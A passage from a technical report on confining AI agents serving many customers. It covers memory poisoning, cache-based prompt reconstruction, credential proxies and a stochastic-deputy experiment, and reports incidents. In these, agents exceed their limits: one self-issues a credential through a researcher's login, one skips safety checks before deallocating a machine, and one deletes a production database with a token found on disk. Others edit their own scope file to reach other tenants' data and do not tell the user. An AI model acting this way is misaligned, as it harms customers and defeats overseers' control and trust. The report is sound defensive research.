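If the payroll firm's database doesn't use AWS's permission system, the proxy could log in with a separate database account for each customer, or the database could apply its own filter to every query. The firm also has to close any route around these controls. AWS notes that checks at a gateway protect an agent's runtime only if all traffic passes through that gateway. The same applies to traffic leaving the microVM, so the microVM should be able to contact only the proxy.

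### What survives the end of the session

When the manager's session ends, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory. By default, a session ends after 15 minutes without activity or eight hours of running, and the operator can stop it at any time. The session identifier remains valid, though, and the next request that uses it starts another microVM. If the operator has configured persistent storage, the new microVM has the old files.

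Agents also leave data in services outside the microVM. Each of these services can carry one customer's data, or an attacker's instructions, into another customer's cell unless the firm divides that service too.

#### Memory

An agent's long-term memory consists of notes it saves in one session and retrieves in another. Suppose a hidden instruction in customer 17's ticket makes the agent save the note "Changes to bank details no longer need a confirmation call." If all 200 instances share one memory store, an instance working for customer 18 might retrieve the note and follow it. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction in persistent memory loads again each time the agent starts. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey on agent memory, cites work by Men and colleagues in which poisoned content spread more readily through shared memory than through separate ones.

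Private data can spread in the same way. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues with synthetic users, in which a search of pooled memories returned another user's entries. Separate stores prevented this, as did filtering by owner or checking the owner of each result. For the payroll firm, separate stores are the safest of the three, because the other two need code that works correctly on every search. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that, for convenience, operators often fail to separate memory on a shared backend.

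Dividing memory stops instances from learning from each other. If the instance at customer 17 works out why a tax office keeps rejecting a certain form, the other 199 have to work it out again. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a system called ShareMem that separates reusable experience from each user's preferences so that agents can share the experience, though the paper adds that real use would need consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. The firm could have an employee review such lessons before copying them to other cells. That would be slow, but a bad lesson copied automatically would reach every customer.

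#### Caches

A cache stores earlier results for reuse. If the payroll software caches one customer's employee list under the label "current staff" without a customer number, the next customer to ask for current staff might receive the first customer's list.

The server running the language model can also cache its intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which saves computation. An attacker who can tell whether a guess was already in the cache can reconstruct someone else's prompt piece by piece. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security in systems that use MCP, describes experiments in which researchers recovered large portions of other users' queries through such a cache. Giving each customer a separate cache prevents this, but the server must then repeat some computation. A firm that rents its model from another company should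 ask how that company divides its cache.

#### Search indexes

Many agents search a vector database, which stores each document as a list of numbers so that a query finds documents with a similar meaning. The search doesn't check who owns a document, so if 200 customers' documents share one index, the closest match to customer 17's question may belong to customer 18. *Systematization of Knowledge* notes that an attacker can word a query to closely match another tenant's documents. A filter like the one in the clinic sample helps only if every query includes it. AWS shows a more reliable arrangement, with a separate vector database for each tenant.

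#### Files

Shared folders let several agents work with the same data, but they also let one agent pass harmful goals to another. The survey of memory security describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through system prompts and then disabled their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

File permissions may also protect less than they appear to. On AgentCore's persistent file systems, an operator can mark a file as private, but inside the microVM every access check succeeds because the agent is the only user. The payroll firm should therefore mount only customer 17's folder rather than rely on permissions to hide the other 199.

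#### Logs

AgentCore records the text of each command it runs in a session, so any salary or password an agent includes in a command ends up in the log. Conversation records raise the same problem. Microsoft's *Security Overview* for Azure SRE Agent states that the service discards full query results but may keep excerpts in the stored conversation. Logs can also carry instructions, because an agent that investigates a fault reads log lines, and anyone who can cause an error message may be able to choose some of its words. The payroll firm should keep a separate log for each customer and treat the contents as untrusted.

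#### Outbound network access

An instance with unrestricted internet access can send customer 17's payroll anywhere. The usual remedy is to allow connections only to approved destinations, but data can also leave through an approved destination. If the agent may contact a storage service, a hidden instruction can include the key to an attacker's account there, and a filter that checks only the address would let the upload through. Anthropic had this problem and changed its proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. Two of the payroll firm's cells could also exchange data through an approved service that both can write to, so each cell should also have its own account there.

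### How Microsoft rebuilt Azure SRE Agent

After running Azure SRE Agent in production for a year, Microsoft redesigned it around controls that the agent can't touch. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, two of the engineers, Mehta and Agarwal (2026), describe four early failures, none involving an attacker, that prompted the redesign.

- During a test, the agent's token for the code-hosting service GitHub expired. The agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for later use.
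- The agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository and repeated it in its report on the investigation. It also stored the credential in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- Its instructions required five safety checks before it deallocated a virtual machine, which shuts the machine down and releases its hardware. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent recalled a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

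Microsoft responded with four layers of enforcement. The first separates the agent's tools and the code it writes from its harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, fetches credentials and applies policy. These had all shared one machine, which let the agent read its own login procedure. The agent could also have modified or stopped any checks added to that machine, so tools and generated code now run in a microVM for each agent, while the harness runs elsewhere. A network boundary blocks outbound connections by default, and the agent can't change that boundary.

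Agents commonly enforce file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found this in all four popular open-source agents they examined. All four also mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single model context.

The second layer is a credential proxy. Standard programs such as git ask for a credential in the usual way and receive a placeholder. Each placeholder has four limits:

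- It works only during the tool call that requested it.
- It works only for the destination approved for that call, so a placeholder for one code repository fails at another.
- It permits only the approved operation. A placeholder for uploading one branch of code can't change the repository's settings.
- It works once, and a copy sent again gets nothing.

If all four checks pass, the proxy adds a short-lived credential to the outgoing request. These credentials can remain valid after a single call. Microsoft says the tokens for an agent's main identity last about an hour, so they are well worth keeping out of the microVM.

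A proxy can't help when a secret arrives as ordinary data, as it did in the code repository. A filter can remove secrets from a tool's output before the model reads it, but only the secrets it recognises. Microsoft was still piloting such a filter internally in August 2026.

The third layer, which was the least finished, determines which actions may go ahead without human approval. Mehta and Agarwal write that every change to production still needed that approval. The agent could read on its own, and the system blocked deletions. Microsoft was building an independent guard to score each proposed action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Restarting an unresponsive test machine might then proceed automatically, while the same command would need approval if it targeted a critical server or was based on a missing check.

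Microsoft's product documentation describes looser controls. Customers can choose an autonomous mode in which the agent acts without waiting for approval. Microsoft lists this mode as the default for incident response plans, even though it recommends requiring approval in production. The approval buttons cover only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send an email without approval. It therefore seems safest to read the engineers' statement as a description of how Microsoft ran the agent, and to check the settings of each deployment.

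The fourth layer separates colleagues who share an agent but have different rights. Before the model starts reasoning, the system uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memory, credentials and network destinations the session gets. The environment may restrict the caller's authority further, and the agent can never expand it. A junior employee can't get the agent to do something that only an administrator may do, or plant a note in memory that influences an administrator's later session.

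At the payroll firm, this would partly separate an employer's staff from one another, which a customer boundary does not do. An employee of customer 17 who wrote to the agent directly would get a session with only that employee's rights. But if the payroll manager asked the agent to process an expense claim, an instruction hidden in the claim would still run with the manager's rights.

The same system also separates customers. According to Microsoft, each agent has its own microVM, storage account, network proxy and identity, and each customer has a separate database. The identity's permissions cover the resource groups that the customer selects, so the customer decides how large the cell is. The cell can now extend beyond Azure. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud* announced built-in connections to both in public preview. If a customer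 connects all three clouds, one agent has access to all of them, and a single failure could affect systems in each.

Mehta and Agarwal report no measurements, such as how many improper requests the proxy refused or how often it blocked legitimate work. They describe security gaps that Microsoft had only recently closed. In one, an action that the system blocked in one tool was still available through another. In another, an MCP server could quietly expand what it did after Microsoft had approved it. Callahan reports that Microsoft disclosed a second flaw in August 2026, this one in the service around the agent. A missing authorisation check, with a severity of 9.9, let attackers get past the agent's security boundary. Customers had no patch to install, because Microsoft runs the service.

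### Would a cell have stopped the four failures?

None of the four failures involved one customer's agent reaching another customer's systems. A credential limited to one customer would therefore have stopped none of them by itself. The rest of the confinement mechanism does better:

| Failure | Single-customer credential alone | With a separate harness, a credential proxy and a closed network |
| --- | --- | --- |
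| Agent obtained its own credential | Not stopped, and the new credential might open other cells | Stopped |
| Agent uploaded an image to a public service | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Agent saved a customer's secret to memory | Not stopped | Not stopped, but separate memory keeps the secret in that customer's cell |
| Agent wrongly deallocated a machine | Not stopped | Not stopped |

The self-issued credential is the most worrying for partitioning because the agent's access came from a researcher's login, and nothing ensured that it matched the agent's original limits. At the payroll firm, an instance that persuaded a support engineer to log in could acquire the engineer's access to all 200 customers. The firm therefore also has to block the login service and keep usable tokens out of the microVM.

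A cell boundary would have kept the agent away from other customers' machines, but it would not have stopped the agent from deallocating this one. The agent had permission to deallocate machines, used an approved route and stayed within its customer's resources. Better evidence or a person might have prevented the deallocation. Microsoft's planned guard is meant for this kind of case and would treat a missing safety check as a reason to stop.

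The payroll firm could have the same failure even if every request stayed inside customer 17's cell. Suppose a pay run stalls while the service that lists completed payments is down. The agent remembers that rerunning a stalled pay run was harmless last month, so it reruns this one, and all of customer 17's staff are paid twice. To prevent that, the payment tool would have to refuse a rerun until it could confirm which payments had already gone out.

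## Why is it not enough to check which customer the agent names?

Some of the payroll firm's users look after more than one employer. An outside accountant might run the payroll for customers 17, 18 and 19, so her login covers all three. Suppose she opens a ticket about customer 17, and the agent needs that company's payslips for March. The tool has to know whose payslips to return, and the usual design lets the caller name the customer:

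```
get_payslips(customer_id, month)
```

The server looks up which customers the accountant may access, checks that customer_id is one of them, and limits the database query to that customer. A request for customer 42 fails. Baig and colleagues call this parameter-mediated authorization and consider it by far the most common way to keep tenants apart.

Many agents lack even this much protection. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the user is entitled to use the values the model fills in. In a demonstration with LangChain and a mock payment system, a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's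 account succeeded.

### How every check can pass

For an ordinary program, the entitlement check is enough. When the accountant clicks on customer 17, the web page's code sends the number 17, and an attacker who wants it to send 18 must change the code or steal her login. When a language model fills in customer_id, the number depends on everything the model has read, so a line in an attached document asking for customer 18's payslips "for comparison" may be enough to change it. If the number changes, the check still passes because the accountant may see customer 18's records too, and the server returns them even though every component has worked as designed.

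The possible damage follows from the reach formula, Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) over every t in the entitlement E(p). For the accountant, E(p) = {17, 18, 19}, so one successful injection can reach

Reachable(p) = Rows(17) ∪ Rows(18) ∪ Rows(19).

If the three companies have 40, 60 and 300 employees, an agent handling a ticket about the 40-person company can access 400 people's salaries. The check still protects the firm's other 197 customers. It also works well for a payroll manager whose login covers only customer 17, because the agent can't reach a second customer. But it doesn't limit an agent acting for one of the firm's own support engineers, who is allowed to access all 200. Baig and colleagues found similarly uneven access in the hotel-management system they studied, where most users could access little and a few portfolio operators could access much more.

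### From the confused deputy to the stochastic deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an earlier form of this problem in a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission for that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

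Hardy concluded that the underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which it was using. He considered having the compiler block users' output to the system directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files unprotected. His solution was a capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no such capability to give.

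The accountant's agent differs slightly from the compiler. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which the agent can access a resource that the user giving the command can't. The agent's reading of customer 18's payslips doesn't meet this definition, because the accountant may read them too. The person without authority is whoever wrote the line in the attachment. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) observe that the user who requests a task, the actor that chooses an action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Comparing the agent's rights with the user's therefore doesn't show where the request came from.

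Baig and colleagues call such an agent a stochastic deputy. They define it by three conditions:

- It has authority over more resources than the current request needs, and it selects which to use.
- Nothing guarantees that its selection is correct, and the same input may produce different selections.
- Instructions and data reach it through a single channel, so anyone who can place text there competes with the user.

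A remedy can't depend on the agent knowing whose instructions it is following, because they all arrive through the same channel. Capabilities alone don't solve this. If the firm gave the agent one for each of the accountant's three customers, an attacker could still persuade it to use the wrong one. Testing can't rule out the agent choosing wrongly either, so Baig and colleagues conclude that the design must take the choice away from the model.

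### Five design rules

Their design has five rules, here applied to the payroll firm:

1. **No tool accepts an argument that selects a customer.** The payslip tool becomes `get_payslips(month)`.
2. **The user's entitlement comes only from a signed token.** The server ignores any other statement of identity in the request.
3. **The filter sits below the tools.** Either the database or a single module adds it to every query. With 30 tools and 20 tables, programmers could otherwise forget it in as many as 600 places.
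4. **The filter covers every table in a query.** Limiting the main table to one customer doesn't limit the other tables that the query draws on.
5. **One function removes unnecessary personal data from all results.** A new tool then gets this protection even if its author never thinks about it.

Software can misread the token. During development, the hotel system's software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and converted them to ordinary ones, so permission groups that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel. The corrected version accepts only the digits 0 to 9, with no leading zeros.

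Baig and colleagues think the rule about other tables is the one developers miss most often. In the worst case they audited in the hotel database, 15.72% of the rows pointed to another hotel's record, because a returning guest kept the record an earlier hotel had created. The payroll firm could have the same problem with someone who works part time for customers 17 and 18. If both employers share one personal record, a correctly filtered list of customer 17's payslips might include an address or phone number that only customer 18 had collected.

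*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) supports filtering on the server with tests of a separate system, which provided document search for several tenants on shared infrastructure. Without a filter, 98% to 100% of probes returned another tenant's data. Filtering on the server by the verified user's attributes eliminated the leaks. The unfiltered system had no tenant check at all, so its failure was cruder than the accountant's.

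### What the agents did

To find out whether removing the customer argument matters in practice, Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials on tools for reading hotel reservations. Each agent acted for a user who was entitled to three hotels and working in one. The researchers compared three interfaces:

- a tool with a hotel parameter, where the server checked the user's entitlement;
- the same tool without the parameter, where the session determined the hotel;
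- the tool with the parameter, plus a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data and to ignore any request to do so.

The experiment used four kinds of request. One was a harmless control. In another, the user gave a plausible pretext, saying they were preparing a comparison and needed a second hotel's figures. The other two were attacks, one written to look like a privileged system directive and one hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed another hotel's data in any tool result, whatever the agent reported.

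The eight model configurations were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, three tiers of GPT-5.6 and two small open-weight models. Not every model faced every combination. The plausible pretext produced these leaks:

| Model | Hotel parameter | No parameter | Parameter plus prompt rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
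| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Two small open-weight models | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

With the hotel parameter, agents tried to read the second hotel's data in 26 trials, and the server returned it in all 26. Only the 15 agents running GPT-5.6 held back. Several of the others asked about authorisation but supplied the figures anyway.

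The pretext is arguably not an attack, since a user entitled to both hotels asked for both, so 26 of 41 may not be a fair measure of attackers' success. Baig and colleagues chose the request because it is ambiguous. Neither the model nor a filter for malicious text can tell from the wording whether the comparison has been approved, so the interface has to determine that.

The two injection attacks are better evidence about attackers. With the hotel parameter, they caused leaks in 46 of 132 trials, and the server again granted every attempt. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini obeyed the fake directive in all 18 trials each, while Claude and GPT-5.6 never did. Gemini followed the hidden guest note in 9 of 18 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in none. Claude resisted all 26 injections but leaked in all 18 trials with the polite business request. This is the most useful result for an operator choosing a model, because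 it shows that a good score on prompt injection is a poor guide to how an agent will handle a plausible request that goes beyond its task.

Without the parameter, no call naming another hotel succeeded, although 24 of the 56 agents given the pretext visibly tried to get the data. Twelve of the 56 then got it by changing which hotel their session was permitted to access. Agents with a command line could do this because the experiment stored that setting in an ordinary file. None of the 12 told the user what they had done. Some Claude agents considered doing the same but declined, one because it would be "circumventing the control rather than working within it."

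The researchers first suspected that command-line access explained the difference. They ran Claude 15 times with it and 15 times without, and it never leaked. An agent needs this kind of access to change its own scope, but whether it tries depends on the model. An operator can control the access more reliably than it can control the model's tendencies, which may change with the next release.

Removing the parameter therefore helps little if the agent can edit the scope that replaces it. The deployed hotel system puts the scope in a signed token, and its server rejected every altered or unsigned token the researchers sent. They did not test whether it accepted a valid one. At the payroll firm, the credential proxy would hold the token outside the agent's environment. The evidence comes from one hotel system, and three of the four researchers work for the company that runs it, so the exact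 rates may not carry over to payroll. The server's behaviour should carry over, because any server that checks only entitlement will grant a request for any customer the caller is entitled to access.

### Why a perfect score didn't make the prompt rule a boundary

The prompt rule produced no leaks in 33 trials, and it takes far less work than rebuilding every tool. Baig and colleagues still don't count it as a boundary, partly because that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true leak rate of up to about 10%.

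Even that figure overstates the evidence for the rule, because 15 of the 33 trials used GPT-5.6, which had refused the same request without any rule. In the 18 Claude trials, the rule reduced leaks from 18 of 18 to none. That is a large effect, but 18 trials without a leak are still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 18%. No one tested the rule on Gemini or GPT-5.4 mini, the models that had obeyed the most injected instructions.

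Other models do break rules about which rows they may read. In a small study in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026), models wrote database queries under such rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 violated them in 2.82% of cases and DeepSeek-Coder in 50.34%.

More trials would give a better estimate of the prompt rule's failure rate, but the next model update could change that rate. A rule that failed once in a thousand requests would allow about 50 disclosures in a month with 50,000 requests. The tool without a customer parameter has no comparable rate, because no call to it can name another customer. The payroll firm should still include the prompt rule, since it takes almost no effort to add and probably reduces the number of attempts to name another customer, but the firm can't rely on it to keep customers' salary data separate.

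### What filtering in the database costs

Many databases can apply the customer filter through row-level security. An administrator attaches a condition to a table, and the database adds it to every query on that table. The hotel system uses MySQL, which lacks this feature, so Baig and colleagues built an equivalent from views, which are stored queries that behave like tables. The application's account can read the views but not the underlying tables, so querying a table directly returns an error.

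Their weaker alternative is a module in the application that adds the filter to each query. Programmers can't forget the filter, but the account can still read everything, so any code that bypasses the module can reach every tenant's data. The deployed hotel system uses this version because changing the production database would have required separate approval. The researchers tried the full system with the views only on a local copy.

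According to PostgreSQL's documentation, superusers always bypass row-level security policies and a table's owner normally does too, so the agent's tools must not log in as either. These policies also protect data better when the agent is limited to fixed tools than when it can write its own queries. Espiritu and Cash (2026) showed in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* that someone who can write elaborate queries may infer hidden rows from PostgreSQL's response times.

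The filter can also make queries much slower. Databases find rows quickly with an index, a sorted structure that lets them go straight to the rows for customer 17. The accountant's scope is a list of three customers, however, and the obvious ways to test a row against a list stored in the session pass the row's customer number through a function. The database then can't jump to the right part of the index and reads all of it. Joining the table to the list avoids this. With the payroll firm's names, the two forms look like this in MySQL:

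```sql
-- reads the whole index
WHERE JSON_CONTAINS(@scope, CAST(customer_id AS JSON))

-- looks up each permitted customer
JOIN JSON_TABLE(@scope, '$[*]' COLUMNS (t INT PATH '$')) allowed
  ON customer_id = allowed.t
```

On the largest indexed table in the hotel system, with three hotels in scope, the function took a median of 5,781 milliseconds and the join 101, a 57-fold difference. That slowdown comes from a poor way of writing the filter, so it doesn't measure how much isolation slows queries in general. With the three hotels' numbers written directly into it, the query took 81 milliseconds, but then the application has to assemble the filter, which the design was meant to avoid.

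The join helps only where an index on the tenant number exists, and about a fifth of the tables the tools could use had none. It can also lose the index if the tenant number is stored as text in one table and as a number in another. In a separate measurement, the researchers compared the deployed module with the join as the number of hotels in scope grew:

| Hotels in scope | Deployed module | Join in a view |
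| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,378 ms | 186 ms |
| 3 | 444 ms | 383 ms |
| 10 | 1,065 ms | 892 ms |
| 15 | 10,005 ms | Not measured |
| 20 | 10,117 ms | 1,549 ms |

In this system, the safer design was also faster. As the number of hotels grew from 10 to 15, the database changed how it found rows for the deployed module, and the query became about ten times slower. Baig and colleagues blame the lack of an index combining the hotel number with the marker for deleted records. They couldn't add one to the copy they were measuring, so this explanation is untested.

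Opening a new database connection for each request added another 638 milliseconds, partly because the researchers connected through a private network link. Reusing connections would be faster, but a connection that still had the previous user's scope could return that user's data to the next user. The researchers now think it would be worth considering reusing connections and resetting the scope each time, but they haven't built this.

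Other studies suggest that simple filters need not slow queries much. Arceo and Narsing measured negligible overhead for theirs. Pradhan, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Compliance in Databases*, note that a single condition usually adds no measurable overhead, while rules that depend on several tables can slow queries considerably. They compared four ways of enforcing such rules in PostgreSQL, and none was best in every case. Shakya, Pappachan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies*, report that rewriting queries to make better use of indexes improved performance by up to 2 to 10 times with 200 to 1,200 rules.

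The payroll firm can avoid most of this by limiting each session to one customer. The filter then compares against a single number, which databases handle well. The firm should still check how its database runs the query, since the deployed hotel module was surprisingly slow even with one hotel.

### The entitlement is still wider than the task

The design's formal goal is weaker than the experiment makes it look. Baig and colleagues require that, for any sequence of tool calls σ, even one chosen by an attacker,

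Rows(σ) ⊆ the union of Rows(t) over every t in E(p).

The right-hand side is Reachable(p), the same set of records that made the original problem serious. A server that takes a customer parameter and checks entitlement correctly also meets this goal. All 26 leaks under the plausible pretext met it, because the user was entitled to the second hotel.

The tool without a parameter did better because the researchers had tied each session to one hotel. The general design doesn't require that, and takes the user's whole entitlement from the token. When a tool must work on a single tenant, the agent calls another tool to list the permitted tenants, then picks one. An agent acting for the accountant would see customers 17, 18 and 19, and an attacker could persuade it to pick 18. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that they aim only to limit reads to the user's entitlement, not necessarily to the tenant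 intended for the session, which leaves the accountant's original problem largely unsolved.

In *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, a paper on high-performance computing, Li (2026) argues for a narrower boundary. Researchers who share a supercomputer often belong to several projects, and an agent working for one researcher commonly inherits access to all of that person's projects. In Li's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. A malicious instruction in the job's log leads the agent to read project B, which the user also belongs to. The computer records a valid user reading files that the user may read. Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent and argues that it violated the boundary of the debugging task, since the account's permissions allowed every step. The paper reports no experiments, but the Baig trials provide some of the missing evidence,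 because their agents often crossed from one permitted hotel to another.

### Adding the task to the boundary

For the payroll firm, this means adding one more set to the formula. Let T be the customers that the current task needs. The agent's reach should then be

Reachable(p, task) = the union of Rows(t) over every t in E(p) ∩ T.

For the accountant's ticket, E(p) is {17, 18, 19} and T is {17}, so the agent can reach the records of 40 people instead of 400. The intersection also prevents a task from adding a customer the user isn't allowed to access. If someone set T to {17, 42}, the intersection would still be {17}.

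This works only if something other than the model sets T before the model reads the ticket. The firm's website already records which customer's page the accountant was on when she opened the ticket. It can put that customer's number in a signed token for the session, and the database can filter on it. If she wants to compare two customers, she should have to select the second one on the website, because the agent can't reliably distinguish a request she typed from one in an attachment.

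Tying the session to customer 17 still lets the agent do anything its tools allow for that customer. A ticket to correct one tax code also limits which employee's record the agent should change and how. Such limits are easily lost when software turns an approved task into a credential. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system issues a general permission to send email, which the mail service correctly accepts even if the agent writes to Bob. The paper proposes that everything the issued credentials and checks allow must fall within the policy the user approved. By that standard, a credential to edit all of customer 17's records is too broad for correcting one tax code.

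Software can try to infer narrower permissions from the task itself. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to predict from a task description which of 15 permissions the agent would need, such as reading a database or sending external email. On tasks for an invented company, limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the total, weighted by risk. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but about 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% includes these wrongly removed permissions, so readers should consider it alongside the 21%. An attacker who can alter the task description can also get too many permissions approved. The payroll firm has no reason to accept that risk when choosing the customer, because the website already has the customer's number.

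A stricter approach authorises each action together with its details. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that every service work out from the user's request which call to expect. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance and the balance is $400, the paying bank accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about one of $101. On the researchers' own benchmark, the system accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. The approach relies on the user stating the task unambiguously and on each service having a language model that correctly translates the task into the expected call. "Set Ana's tax code to 1257L" would be specific enough, but a service couldn't tell from "Sort out Ana's tax" which change the accountant wants.

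Li raises the same difficulty for scientific work, where users often don't know what a task will involve until they have started. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first and asking separately for anything more. If the accountant asked why customer 17's tax bill had risen, the agent could begin with read-only access to that company's payroll. If it found a wrong tax code, it could propose the correction, and the accountant could approve a credential to change only that record.

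## What have real incidents shown about missing and surviving boundaries?

Six cases from 2025 and 2026 show how boundaries fail outside experiments. Some involved damage by an agent, others by a software fault or a human attacker. One is a weakness that researchers reported without knowing of anyone who had exploited it.

| Case | Intended boundary | What crossed it | What limited the damage | What is disputed or unclear |
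| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The staging environment | A token for the whole hosting account | The hosting company recovered the data | How narrow the tokens could be, and what happened to the backups |
| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Not disclosed | A role with broader permissions than expected | Not disclosed | Whether to blame the agent or its permissions |
| AgentCore default roles, April 2026 | One agent's own resources | Permissions for every agent in the account | No known attack | Very little |
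| Asana, May and June 2025 | One customer's data | A bug in a shared server | Users' permissions, then a shutdown | Whether anyone saw another company's data |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | One customer's connected systems | Stolen tokens for hundreds of customers | Limits on where the tokens worked and what they opened | How the attackers reached the tokens |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | A sealed test network | An open internet connection | Different in each incident | How far the models' own judgement was at fault |

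### A staging task that deleted a production database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records, and runs it on a cloud platform called Railway. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

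1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for the storage attached to a service.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent one request with that token, and Railway's API deleted a production volume without asking for confirmation.

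The deletion took nine seconds. The agent was working on a staging task, but it could read a file containing a token that worked in production, so it could reach production from the start. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. But if the token had worked only in staging, a wrong guess would have deleted only some test data. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands that it had been operating under. The rule named commands in git, a program for managing versions of code, so it didn't literally cover deleting a volume through an API.

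The rental companies that used PocketOS appear to have shared the deleted database. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. If each company had had its own volume, the request would have deleted only one company's bookings, although an agent with the same token could then have deleted the rest.

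#### Could PocketOS have used a narrower token?

Crane complains that Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens already existed and that this one had the broadest access available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that "the path of least resistance" led to too much access. Railway's *Public API*, the platform's current documentation, lists these levels:

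| Token | What it reaches |
| --- | --- |
| Account | Every workspace and resource the user can access |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace |
| Project | One environment, such as staging, in one project |
| OAuth | Whatever the user approves when connecting an outside application |

Railway is right about environments, since a project token for staging wouldn't have worked in production. Crane has a better case about limiting which operations a token allows, because the first three tokens differ in where they work and the documentation lists no version that can only manage domains. OAuth permissions offer finer control. In its instructions for AI agents, Railway lists viewer, member and admin levels for them and advises choosing "the narrowest token that does the job".

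That advice might not have helped PocketOS. A company usually attaches its web domains to its production service, so the narrowest token for managing them would probably have been a project token for production. Nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token can't delete a production volume. PocketOS needed either a token limited to domains or a way to keep the production token out of files that a staging agent could open.

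#### What happened to the backups?

According to Crane, Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion also erased the backups. He cites a line in Railway's documentation that reads "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer.

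In Abdelwahab's later account, Railway recovered the database and PocketOS got all its data back. He says Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own backups. He also says the deletion made the customer's backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests they still existed. However, Railway's remedy was to delay the deletion of backups as well, which suggests that the request had started to delete them. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

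The two accounts mostly describe different points in time. Crane wrote while his company was running on the old backup, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* covered the case at that stage. Anyone who read only that article would conclude that three months of bookings were permanently lost.

Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the API, which gives customers time to notice a mistake and undo it. The delay doesn't reduce what a token can reach, so operators still need backups that the agent's credential can't delete.

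Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects and offers a fixed set of tools. He says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. This is safer, but an agent connected to the MCP server could still find a token left on disk, as the PocketOS agent did.

### An AWS role with too many permissions

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that one of Amazon's own agents had caused an outage the previous December in AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, an AI coding tool, change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing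 system*.

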